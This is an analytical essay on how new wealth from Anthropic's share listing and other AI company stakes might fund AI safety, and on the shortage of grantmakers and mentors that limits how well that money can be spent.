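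Anthropic runs a programme that matches the shares its staff pledge to charity. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. A longer-serving employee who gives $1 million in shares therefore sends $4 million to charity. Anthropic's giving also costs its other shareholders. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the company disclosed a non-cash expense for the giving to prospective investors.

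Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. If that baseline is the $83 listing price, as TechCrunch reported, a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund, from about $70 billion to almost $150 billion. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic controls how it spends the money.

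The OpenAI Foundation differs from all of these because it is a nonprofit that already owns its shares. Its stake of about 26% would have been worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $850 billion. This money can reach good causes without anyone keeping a personal promise, but the foundation decides when to sell and what to support. AI resilience is only one of its three initial programmes. 凤凰网 reports that the foundation gave $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, an average of about $200,000 each at most.

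### From $37.8 billion to $112 billion

The best-known early estimate of the founders' pledges appeared in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in March 2026. Transformer is a news site about AI that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. It used a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of Anthropic, which investors had just valued at $380 billion:

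7 × 1.8% × 80% × $380 billion ≈ $38.3 billion

Transformer rounded each founder's pledge down to $5.4 billion and multiplied by seven to get $37.8 billion. Anthropic's share filing in October listed about 1.69 billion shares for the seven founders together, which replaces the Forbes guess.

| Price used | Value of the founders' pledges |
|---|---|
| February 2026 funding round, with Forbes's estimate of their stakes | $37.8 billion |
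| Last private share price before the listing, about $59 | $79.4 billion |
| Listing price on 18 November, $83 | $112 billion |
| Closing price on 23 November, $87.64 | about $118 billion |

Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November, but the estimate of the pledges only tripled, because the share count implies that the founders own about 9.4% of the company, compared with 12.6% in the Forbes figures. Either Forbes guessed too high or Anthropic has since issued many new shares, or probably both.

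TechCrunch published a larger figure of $156 billion in the week of the listing, but it excludes the founders and combines the Public Benefit Fund, about $23 billion of staff pledges and about $53 billion of matching shares, all valued at $95 a share. If Anthropic matches every pledged share, those numbers imply that about two-thirds of the staff pledges come from people who qualify for the three-to-one match. At the listing price, the total falls to $136 billion, and adding the founders' $112 billion brings it to about $250 billion.

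Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe produced another widely shared estimate in May. Ransohoff calculated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The figure is similar to Transformer's, but it is an annual sum that covers several companies and every charitable cause.

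### What anyone has given so far

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | $112 billion | within a year of the listing, some after about 180 days |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | no timetable |
| Staff pledges and company match | $66 billion | mostly from spring 2027 |

These delays come partly from lock-ups, which stop existing shareholders from selling for a fixed period after a listing. Some employees already had cash, because Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion in shares in early 2026. But many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

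The company's own commitments are small by comparison and mostly go to causes other than AI safety. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, of which the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other local causes. The exception is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This is a large sum for advocacy but less than 0.02% of the value of the promised shares.

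### Will they give it, and to what?

In its share filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could legally keep everything. Many rich people have given much less than they promised or delayed giving for decades. David Callahan, who edits the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy. He still expected the founders to follow through, asking what else they would do with so much money.

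The founders also have less reason than most to hold on to their shares. Company founders often keep stock to keep control, but Sataua explains that each of Anthropic's seven founders can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling votes are cast. Anyone who believes that AI will transform the world within a few years also has little reason to wait until retirement to give. These reasons make delay less likely, but the founders could still change their minds. Staff who have put shares into a donor-advised fund cannot take them back, though the money can sit in the account for years.

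Anthropic's share price could also fall. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a drop of 21%. Each $1 change in the price moves the combined value of the pledges, the match and the fund by about $3 billion, twice the funding expected for AI safety in 2026. But the sums are so large that the field could benefit even after a crash. If a tenth of the $250 billion went to AI safety and the shares then lost 80% of their value, $5 billion would remain, or more than three years of giving at the 2026 rate. The worse danger is that OpenAI's shares would probably fall at the same time, so the new donors would protect the field from a collapse in AI stocks less than donors from other industries would.

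Other causes will compete for the money. Global poverty charities and animal welfare groups are preparing to ask for it, and many of the donors come from effective altruism, which has always supported both causes. Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, expecting much more funding for such work in the future. At least one Anthropic founder also plans to give to a government savings scheme for American children.

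The Public Benefit Fund may prove the least useful of the three sources for AI safety. Anthropic describes safety and interpretability research as work it does inside the company, and presents the fund as a way to do other things, such as make large donations to established nonprofits or pay particular groups of people. The only example Anthropic works out in detail is helping workers who lose their jobs to AI.

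One set of guesses, made before the listing, shows how much might be left for AI safety. It assumes that founders own 10% of Anthropic and will spend 17% of that on useful AI safety work, and that staff own 24% and will spend 14% of theirs that way. Outside investors own the other 66%. The author guesses that 5% of this belongs to people who give to AI safety, and that they will spend 70% of it well:

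(10% × 17%) + (24% × 14%) + (66% × 5% × 70%) ≈ 7% of the company

7% of $1.5 trillion is $105 billion. Each percentage is a personal guess and could easily be several times too high. Even a tenth of the $105 billion would be $10.5 billion, or seven years of giving at the 2026 rate.

The same author estimated how much money AI safety nonprofits will ever need before AI far surpasses human abilities. Suppose that they spend $1.5 billion a year now, that their spending grows 1.6-fold each year, and that invested money doubles each year. The cost of all their future spending is then

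$1.5 billion ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6) ≈ $6.7 billion in today's money

Hardly any investor doubles their money every year for long. At a more ordinary return of 10%, funding just five years of the same growth would take about $18 billion today. The new wealth could probably cover either sum. If it did, it would be hard to argue that the field as a whole was short of money, unless the field found something far more expensive to pay for than nonprofit staff.

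### Why this differs from FTX

FTX's donations came from a fraudulent company whose customers had lost their deposits, whereas Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a quarter from selling a real product. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a disease-detection project and was among the first to write about the coming donations, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed.

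Kaufman's reasoning fits how clawbacks work. They recover what the bankrupt company paid out, whereas an employee who donates shares gives away their own property. Cash grants from Anthropic would be more like FTX's, but someone trying to recover them would generally have to show that Anthropic was insolvent when it paid or meant to cheat its creditors. A charity that has sold its donated shares and holds the cash is much safer than an FTX grantee was.

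A charity that is still waiting for money from AI company shares cannot count on getting it. Before FTX collapsed, some people (perhaps hundreds, by one guess) left good jobs because funding seemed plentiful. In early 2026 an Anthropic employee warned people not to make hard-to-reverse career decisions because they expected a stock market listing. The listing has since happened, but the advice still applies to anyone hiring staff on the strength of a pledge that hasn't been paid.

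### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Much AI safety work involves checking what AI companies do, and some involves trying to stop them, so donors who own shares in one of those companies have a financial interest in the results. Transformer expects money to go to groups that test models, study alignment or design practical rules. It thinks that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both want to halt the development of more powerful AI, will probably get little.

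Anthropic could answer that it has publicly supported giving the world the option to slow or pause AI development, and that it expects it would slow or pause its own work if its competitors verifiably did the same. Its critics are not persuaded, since it keeps building more capable models. Even honest donors among its staff will tend to favour projects that assume companies can build advanced AI safely, because people who thought Anthropic's work was reckless would mostly not have joined.

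The larger worry is that organisations may take the money and then have to judge the donors' employer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. METR refuses money from AI companies, from their executives and from anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies, and several other groups have published no policy on gifts from AI company staff.

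A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested some safeguards. Organisations could publish how much of their income comes from people with large stakes in AI companies, and limit that share. The most sensitive ones could refuse large gifts from such people, or ask for long grants that an unhappy donor cannot easily end. The commenter also feared that people would stop arguing for a pause to avoid annoying future funders, and that grantmakers would stop recommending such work even to clients with no connection to AI.

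Such limits would make money from other donors more valuable. A group that takes no more than a quarter of its budget from AI company insiders can accept only $1 from them for every $3 it raises elsewhere, however much they offer.

One critic has proposed a test. If Anthropic wealth captures the field, then within five years it should supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should have grown more slowly than the rest. Neither result would prove capture, because those groups might struggle for other reasons. But if most of the field's funding were independent and its critics were well supported, that would be strong evidence against capture.

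### What leaders thought in February 2026

The 2026 Summit on Existential Security brought together people who work on risks of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Before the event, its organisers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Readers often cite the results as evidence that AI safety leaders think the field is held back by a shortage of talent, not money.

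The statement about talent comes from a summary of memos that attendees wrote for the event, where it appears as a point of broad consensus. The organisers did not say how many memos made this point. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the summary, and the organisers checked it. The separate survey of 59 leaders covered how likely a catastrophe was, when AI would be able to do most jobs, and which risks and kinds of work deserved more resources, but it did not ask whether talent was scarcer than money. The statement is therefore reasonable evidence that many attendees thought so, but it is not a survey result.

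The questions they did answer were more about where resources should go. When asked to choose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, attendees favoured advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. On average they also leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that AI systems themselves seize power, though those who expected advanced AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. "Resources" could mean money or staff, so these answers don't show what the bottleneck is either.

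One critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from like-minded groups centred on effective altruism, and guessed that these groups account for about 30% of the thinking on these risks. Attendees had also received memos by prominent members of these groups before the poll. The organisers accepted that the guest list was selective, but replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos got attention and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

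Another critic named five groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and asked whether the sharpest critics from each had attended. An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented. Who was invited matters a lot for the question of money. Someone who runs a well-funded research group will notice the posts they cannot fill, while a campaigner whom the main funders avoid would be more likely to mention a shortage of money and less likely to be invited.

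### Poor projects in a rich field

Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal projects that Good Ventures funds. Coefficient Giving has a motive to make its recommendations sound attractive, but the estimate agrees with Todd's finding that groups outside Good Ventures' limits faced a much higher bar for funding. A gap that large would soon disappear if money moved freely to the best projects.

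The new donors could close the funding gap for some groups. Think tanks that Good Ventures will not fund for political reasons might find an Anthropic employee who will. So might groups that want several funders so that no single one can shut them down. Even a cautious new donor could help indirectly, by paying for popular research so that older funders can spend their money elsewhere. But if the new donors hand their money to the advisers who already direct most of the field's funding, the same projects will be turned down again. Longview's public fund, for example, looks for projects whose case a wide range of donors can understand, so it is a poor fit for strange or politically risky ones.

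Lobbying groups are likely to gain least. Donor-advised funds face much the same limits on political giving as foundations, and Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving anywhere. Employees can still give to such groups from their own taxed income, and Transformer counted about $400,000 in staff donations to four candidates who support AI safety laws. But an early employee who gives shares to a research charity gets a tax deduction and a three-to-one match. A gift to a lobbying group would probably get neither, so the money behind each $1 for lobbying could have provided at least $4 for research.

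## Are there too few grantmakers?

People who get rich from AI company shares rarely have time to judge research proposals, so most will leave that to advisers. In 2026, several of those advisers argued that too few people do this work and that good projects were going unfunded even though donors were ready to give.

### From application to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a typical grant proceeds. A grantmaker talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues are interested, the grantmaker spends one to three months finding out what the project would do, what could go wrong, and how the group would use a larger or smaller sum. This takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and complex grants can take six months. The grantmaker then writes a fuller case, which senior staff usually decide on within two weeks.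 Legal checks follow, but more than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage are paid. In 2024 the median wait for the money was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 for a foreign university. Grantmakers commonly check on progress every six months, and investigate again if the grant comes up for renewal.

Much of a grantmaker's work is changing proposals rather than accepting or rejecting them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) describes two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. A grantmaker might ask an applicant to expand one part of a budget and cut another, or make half the money depend on reaching a milestone. The grantmaker also has to persuade colleagues, because a grant that looks obviously good after months of studying a subject may not look that way to a busy chief executive. Hazell spent about a third of the time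 on other things, such as advising grantees and training new staff.

Active grantmaking begins before there is an applicant. Muehlhauser's late-2025 job advertisement, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, breaks it into three steps: work out what project would fill an important gap, find someone who could run it, and persuade that person to take the money. Such projects included software to detect the theft of AI models and technology for checking that countries are complying with an AI treaty.

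Active grantmaking takes more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, because an ordinary applicant has already chosen a problem, written a plan and found someone to carry it out. An active grantmaker has to do most of that, perhaps approach several people who say no, and then usually start with a modest grant. In an invented but plausible example, renewing a $20 million grant in 100 hours moves $200,000 an hour, while setting up a new $1 million organisation in 500 hours moves $2,000 an hour. The slower work may still be worth more, because someone would probably have renewed the large grant anyway, but the new organisation might not have existed.

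### "Vetting-constrained"

In March 2019 an anonymous writer asked in a forum post, *EA is vetting-constrained*, why a movement with billions of dollars and many able job-seekers was starting so few organisations. The writer estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use both the money and the people. Grantmakers either thought these projects were too weak or had no time to assess them, and the writer suspected a mixture of the two. A funder had told one founder that it lacked the expertise to judge the project and was relying on references. Another founder had approached four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision.

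Grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. The manager of a fund for projects that support the movement itself had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent longer on each. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought funders had already made the easy grants and that each remaining one needed more work, often because the idea was vague or the team inexperienced. Another commenter thought the scarcest people were the senior experts whom grantmakers consult, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect.

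One reply pointed out that the need for vetting depends on a funder's standards. A funder that accepts everything needs no vetting, and one with impossibly high standards can never do enough of it. A backlog could therefore mean that a funder has too few staff or that its bar is too high.

The Long-Term Future Fund later had a clearer shortage of staff time. Its managers had other jobs and generally each gave it three to ten hours a week. Five people working five hours a week would have had about an hour and a half for each of the 878 applications the fund received in the year to March 2023. Asya Bergal, the outgoing chair, reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the median applicant had recently waited 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, so a few applicants must have waited far longer. Experienced managers kept leaving, and Bergal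 had to give a second opinion on more and more grants.

Hiring less impressive people had not solved the problem. Bergal had sometimes seen weaker evaluators miss a serious flaw or want to reject an excellent project, and so felt obliged to reread the whole application. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, still thought the fund should look for people with less expertise and more time. Kagan had seen busy managers rely on their personal networks, which favoured applicants they already knew, and avoid ambitious new organisations because these took longest to assess. The two accounts are compatible, because Bergal was describing part-time staff with little training and Kagan wanted full-time staff with more support.

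### The case in 2026

Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants in March 2026. This was a low-confidence estimate made in 20 minutes. Counting programme leaders and advisers raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. If philanthropists give $1.5 billion this year, the 30 to 60 grantmakers would average $25–50 million each.

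Money has also grown faster than staff. By Hazell's count, the number of Coefficient Giving staff who make grants on global catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025. Its AI commitments are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. While working there, Hazell regularly saw it reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough, because nobody had time to assess them properly.

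On 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for AI governance projects. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. In May, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, added that the funder would rather have had enough staff to do both.

That post made the boldest claims. Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI in 2026. He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

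A grantmaker would add much less value than the $30 million they would handle, because without them colleagues would probably give away some of the money and the rest would only be delayed. Suppose a dollar spent on AI safety this year does as much good as $1.20 next year. Delaying $30 million by a year then loses the equivalent of $6 million, minus whatever the money earns in the meantime. Avoiding that loss would still justify a very good salary. The loss would be greater if the backlog kept growing, because some of the money might never arrive in time to be useful.

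Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and Hazell was encouraging readers to apply for them. Closing the governance call is stronger evidence of a shortage than their statements, because Coefficient Giving lost applications it would have liked to consider. Funders with no such jobs to advertise have reported similar problems. The writer Scott Alexander runs a small grants programme that covers many subjects besides AI. The programme funded 42 of 654 applicants and rejected some good ideas because it could not examine them closely enough, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, states on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it has limited capacity to evaluate others.

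But a funder can commit a great deal of money without many new staff. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, when staff who had applied in May could hardly have been working there for long.

### Why was money sitting idle?

In April, Scott Alexander asked Hazell why charities did not simply hire some of the many bright young people who wanted such jobs. Hazell replied that the scarcest people were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Under Muehlhauser's post in May, Alexander objected that charities should make this clear in their advertisements, instead of leading thousands of people to apply for jobs they would not get.

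Alexander also doubted that funders needed more grantmakers before they could give more money. Alexander thought five organisations could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hired evaluators, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two, and they recommended millions of dollars for groups like these. Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't hire such people too, if they could do the job well. If the work was too hard for them, Alexander wanted to know, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund might then be doing harm and ought to stop.

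Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell about experience. Some posts required several years of it, but four members of Muehlhauser's team had joined straight from university or around the time of graduate school and soon directed large sums. Muehlhauser also gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. Hiring another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would directly help with only two of them.

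| Why a good group might still lack money | Would another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving help? |
|---|---|
| It wants more of its income from other funders | No, though one at another funder might |
| It could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard | No |
| It has become able to spend more since its last grant, and nobody has had time to check | Yes |
| It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal or expansion | Yes |

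Muehlhauser did not estimate how common each reason was, so we can't judge how much the staff shortage matters. Alexander's information might also have been out of date, since news of a large grant can take time to spread. Another reader noted that nearly all of the five groups had received money from Coefficient Giving, mostly within the past year, though perhaps not as much as Alexander had in mind.

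According to Muehlhauser, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had an easier task because it mostly chose among applications, and many of its grantees already had support from Coefficient Giving. New staff on Muehlhauser's team would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. Muehlhauser sometimes knew discouraging facts about a grantee and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choice. A commenter asked why Coefficient Giving did not tell the other fund, where it could, which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. That would cost far less than hiring somebody.

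This answers Alexander's question about how both funders could be useful, and it suggests a partial solution. Experienced temporary evaluators already do work like checking whether a familiar group can use more money. If Coefficient Giving used more of them for renewals, its permanent staff would have more time to look for founders.

#### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Another commenter divided McAleese's projected 1,400 AI safety workers by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers for each. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would look after fewer than three organisations, and many workers are at companies that need no grants. The commenter thought one person could handle far more than that, especially if many grants were renewals.

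A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that the ratio left out people who would work on safety if they had funding, and that much of a grantmaker's job is bringing such people into the field. The commenter was not convinced, because almost anyone might count as a potential safety worker, and a field with as many grantmakers as workers would have too many grantmakers.

A grantmaker's workload at this ratio depends on the kind of grants they make. If the 28 workers belonged to three organisations with multi-year grants, their grantmaker might make only a few decisions a year. If they were independent researchers who each needed new funding every six months, the grantmaker would make 56 grants a year. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 30% of applications in the year to March 2023. At that rate, the grantmaker would have to read nearly 190 applications a year, or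 almost one every working day. The ratio therefore makes a shortage of staff for large renewals look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a shortage for small grants or active grantmaking.

#### Lower standards for grants, or for grantmakers?

One commenter proposed that funders investigate less if careful investigation takes too long. The same commenter doubted that active grantmaking was worth the effort, because it is hard to pass on a vision to a founder and most talented people already have something good to do. Another had the impression that AI safety funders had already become less rigorous over the past year. Some caution is sensible, because a grant can do harm as well as waste money. One participant cited Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI as a decision that now looked terrible.

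Others asked why Coefficient Giving did not hire the runner-up when it failed to fill a post. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but that many rounds ended with too few people above its standard for the role, and managers had little time to spare. Critics replied that millions of unspent dollars should justify a lower standard or more managers. Bergal's experience is the best defence of Coefficient Giving, since a weak evaluator can take up more of a senior colleague's time than they save. But that happened at a fund with almost no full-time staff or training, and a large funder should be able to give new recruits more help.

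Coefficient Giving extended the deadline to 24 May because of "insufficient applications". It later told rejected candidates that more than 1,500 people had applied. One of them took this as proof that there was no shortage, though the number of applicants does not show how many could do the job. But the advertisement said that a reader's application "could really change how many people we are able to hire", which was true of very few readers.

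#### Does active grantmaking work?

The most useful criticism came from a commenter who said that grantmakers' role depends on the supply of money and good projects. They choose among good projects when money is short, but can approve most of what they see when both are plentiful. The commenter thought AI safety in 2026 had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so extra grantmakers would be useful mainly if they could create good projects. The commenter had seen no convincing evidence that they can, and thought ordinary recruitment and training might be a better use of the money.

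Funders have published little evidence that would settle this. Muehlhauser reported "strong success", including with founders from outside the funder's usual contacts, but gave no figures. Hazell wrote that many of the best examples were too sensitive to publish. One public example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the programme that became MATS, which then trained five people and now takes around 100 at a time. Some students had already started the programme as a side project, so the grant is good evidence for backing small projects early but weaker evidence for headhunting founders.

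According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (August 2026), the fund that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund prefers open applications because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects that no funder would have thought to request. It thinks the shortage is of organisations, and hopes that quick early funding will encourage more people to found them. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, the old fund's last head, also doubted that a shortage of "evaluator hours" was the main obstacle to spending billions well. Parikh was more concerned with whether people in the field could notice important ideas that others had underrated, and thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that ability.

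### Part-timers, regrantors and public reviews

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators bring knowledge from their main jobs but have very little time. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators in the 2026 round were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. He spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt rushed. Another evaluator complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the fund took five months from its deadline to decide and held only one round a year, though some small projects could get money sooner.

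Mowshowitz also wanted to give the chosen projects far more money than the round had available, so those projects were limited by money. Coefficient Giving might not have rated them as highly, but the shortfall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field has enough money and lacks only people to assess projects.

Oliver Habryka's platform *Lightcone Commons*, launched in July 2026, tries to make better use of part-time evaluators. They do not have to read every application, and they receive 2% of the money given on their advice. Habryka planned a first round of $15–25 million, with decisions two months after the deadline and a new round every three months. If a round gave out $20 million, the evaluators would share up to $400,000, which gives good people some reason to take part. But the fee also rewards evaluators for recommending large grants that donors will readily accept.

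Regranting, which the FTX Future Fund used, lets projects get money without waiting for a funding round. On Habryka's platform, a regrantor can give a project $10,000 immediately. If evaluators later decide to fund the same project, the $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget. Regrantors may therefore run out of money if they back projects the evaluators dislike, unless a donor adds more. This limits bad grants but also discourages grants to unusual projects that evaluators would miss.

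Bergal thought regranting appealed to busy people because they could choose the grants that excited them, whereas fund managers had to work through whatever applications arrived. If every grantmaker worked only on grants that excited them, nobody would read good applications from strangers. Regranting therefore works best alongside a fund that promises to consider every application.

Small grants could also train new grantmakers. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested letting many people make tiny grants and giving larger budgets to those who chose well. But results take years. Someone who checked on the first MATS grant in 2020 would have found a small student programme and could not have known what it would become. A supervisor can assess a beginner's reasoning much sooner, and Coefficient Giving now trains some people under supervision. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI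 Safety* describes a fellowship in which newcomers help lead investigations and plan new organisations, under four members of a team that made more than $150 million of grants in 2025.

Public reviews would keep funders from each investigating the same group. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) proposed an open database where AI safety projects list their plans and how much more money they need, and experienced reviewers explain which projects they would support. It began with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists three reviewers for that round. Brooks hoped that people who wrote good reviews would go on to manage budgets of their own.

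Published reviews can also mislead donors. Brooks acknowledged that poor reviews might direct money to harmful projects, that public criticism might hurt applicants, and that the site could become a popularity contest. Reviewers may be less frank about a weak team if the team can read their reviews.

Sharing applications privately is a simpler improvement, and people in effective altruism were already trying it in 2019. A group of small donors then spent about five months trying to discuss it with a larger funder. One objection was that other funders might support projects that the first had rejected for good reason. Habryka's platform has now imported recent applications from several funds, so at least some applicants no longer have to describe the same project repeatedly.

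### How fast can grantmaking teams grow?

Like research groups, grantmaking teams need experienced people to supervise new ones. Muehlhauser's early-career recruits did well, but the team can hire only so many before it needs another manager. Hazell thinks mistakes are also harder to catch than in research, where colleagues can review a paper before it is published. A busy manager cannot easily tell whether someone has misjudged a founder, so funders are slow to give new staff authority over large sums. Hazell also thinks Coefficient Giving has probably hired too slowly.

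The people best qualified to judge research often prefer to do it. When one of them becomes a grantmaker, the field loses a researcher, and how much it gains depends on how much better the grants become. One commenter explained that legal costs and risks also rise with the number of grants, almost regardless of their size, and that grants to individuals or recipients abroad add complications. Outside reviewers can take on some of the scientific judgement, but they cannot do the legal work or advise a new founder for a year. UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, used outside reviewers in the first round of its Alignment Project, which drew more than 800 applications and funded 60.

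Between 2022 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's relevant staff grew by roughly 26–36% a year. If the whole field started with 45 grantmakers and grew by 30% a year, it would have about 100 after three years. If giving reached $5 billion a year by then, each grantmaker would be responsible for about $50 million, compared with about $33 million now. They could do this by making larger grants to organisations they already knew, but small and new projects would then find it harder to get their attention. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving already suggested that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally get funding elsewhere.

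## Why do trained newcomers struggle to find work while organisations struggle to hire?

Research groups, like grantmaking teams, can hire only as fast as their senior staff can supervise newcomers. Meanwhile, thousands of trained juniors now leave fellowships each year looking for jobs.

### From first course to first job

A newcomer often starts with an introductory course, in a university reading group or online with an organisation such as BlueDot Impact. Some go on to a technical bootcamp or a part-time research project. The usual next step is a full-time fellowship, and MATS runs one of the best known. For early 2027, MATS (2026) is offering 12 weeks of research under a mentor, with $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month of compute.

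MATS began with five fellows. By the winter of 2022–23 it had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to *Asa Cooper Strickland*, MATS's profile of a former fellow. In summer 2026 it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and it now runs three cohorts a year instead of two.

MATS still turns away nearly all applicants. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) reported that about 2,200 people applied for one summer programme. An AI model screened and scored the applications, mentors considered the best 600 or so, and about 120 people (5.5%) got offers. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, usually accepts about 3% of applicants.

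Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. By the narrower estimates, that is at least as many people as now work full-time in the whole field. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours board, or about 1,200 a year. Only 43% asked for research skills, which leaves roughly 520 research jobs a year, some of them for senior people. The board misses jobs that employers fill privately, and 2026 may well have more vacancies than the average year. Even so, fellows probably outnumber suitable vacancies several times over.

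This is hard to reconcile with the programmes' own results. MATS used to report that 80% of its earlier alumni had gone on to work in AI safety, and now reports 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found jobs in AI safety this year, the field would gain 1,600 workers and roughly double, whereas at its recent growth rate of 25% a year it would gain about 350.

Several things could explain the gap. Some people complete two fellowships in a year, so the total counts them twice. "Working in AI safety" can also include a doctorate, a grant for independent research or another fellowship, and Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places its alumni have gone. Zurek doubts that most programmes do as well as MATS, especially short or remote ones. Many of this year's fellows will probably not have a permanent job in the field by the end of next year, though nobody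 has tracked them.

Even finishing a MATS fellowship does not make someone easy to employ. When MATS asked mentors about 56 of their fellows in the winter of 2023–24, the mentors thought 77% could be first author of a paper at a leading conference, but only 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team.

### Why supervision is scarce

A mentor helps a newcomer choose a question small enough to answer in the time available. The two then usually meet every week to go over results, look for mistakes and decide which experiment to run next. The mentor also reads drafts and sometimes has to tell the newcomer to abandon a month's work. Newcomers can often write the code themselves, but they lack what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which directions are promising.

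Suppose a senior researcher can spare eight hours a week for supervision. That might be enough for one beginner who needs all eight, or for four people who need two each. If all five would produce similar work, the beginner needs four times as much supervision for the same result. An employer would sensibly prefer the more independent candidates even if they cost more, and might leave a post empty if it could find only beginners.

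An employer that spends a year training a beginner bears the whole cost, but another employer may then hire that person. Each employer would therefore rather somebody else did the training, which makes it hard for beginners to become independent. This is a good reason for philanthropists to pay for fellowships.

People in effective altruism had noticed the problem years earlier. In *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards*, Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, distinguished three kinds of help that people tended to confuse (Raemon, 2021). Mentors teach skills and help people plan careers. Managers work out what an organisation needs done and who should do it. "Mysterious old wizards" are respected people who seek someone out, perhaps for a single lunch, and tell them to be more ambitious. Arnold guessed that the movement was shortest of managers, closely followed by mentors.

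Arnold saw no quick way to get more of either. The best mentors were already mentoring, and every extra hour they spent on it would take time from other valuable work. People with more free time usually knew less, and a newcomer could teach someone even newer little more than what to read. Wizards were attractive because their role took so little time, but Arnold had tried to check whether they mattered and found no clear answer. One reader replied that the prospect of a job offer had given them much the same encouragement as a wizard would.

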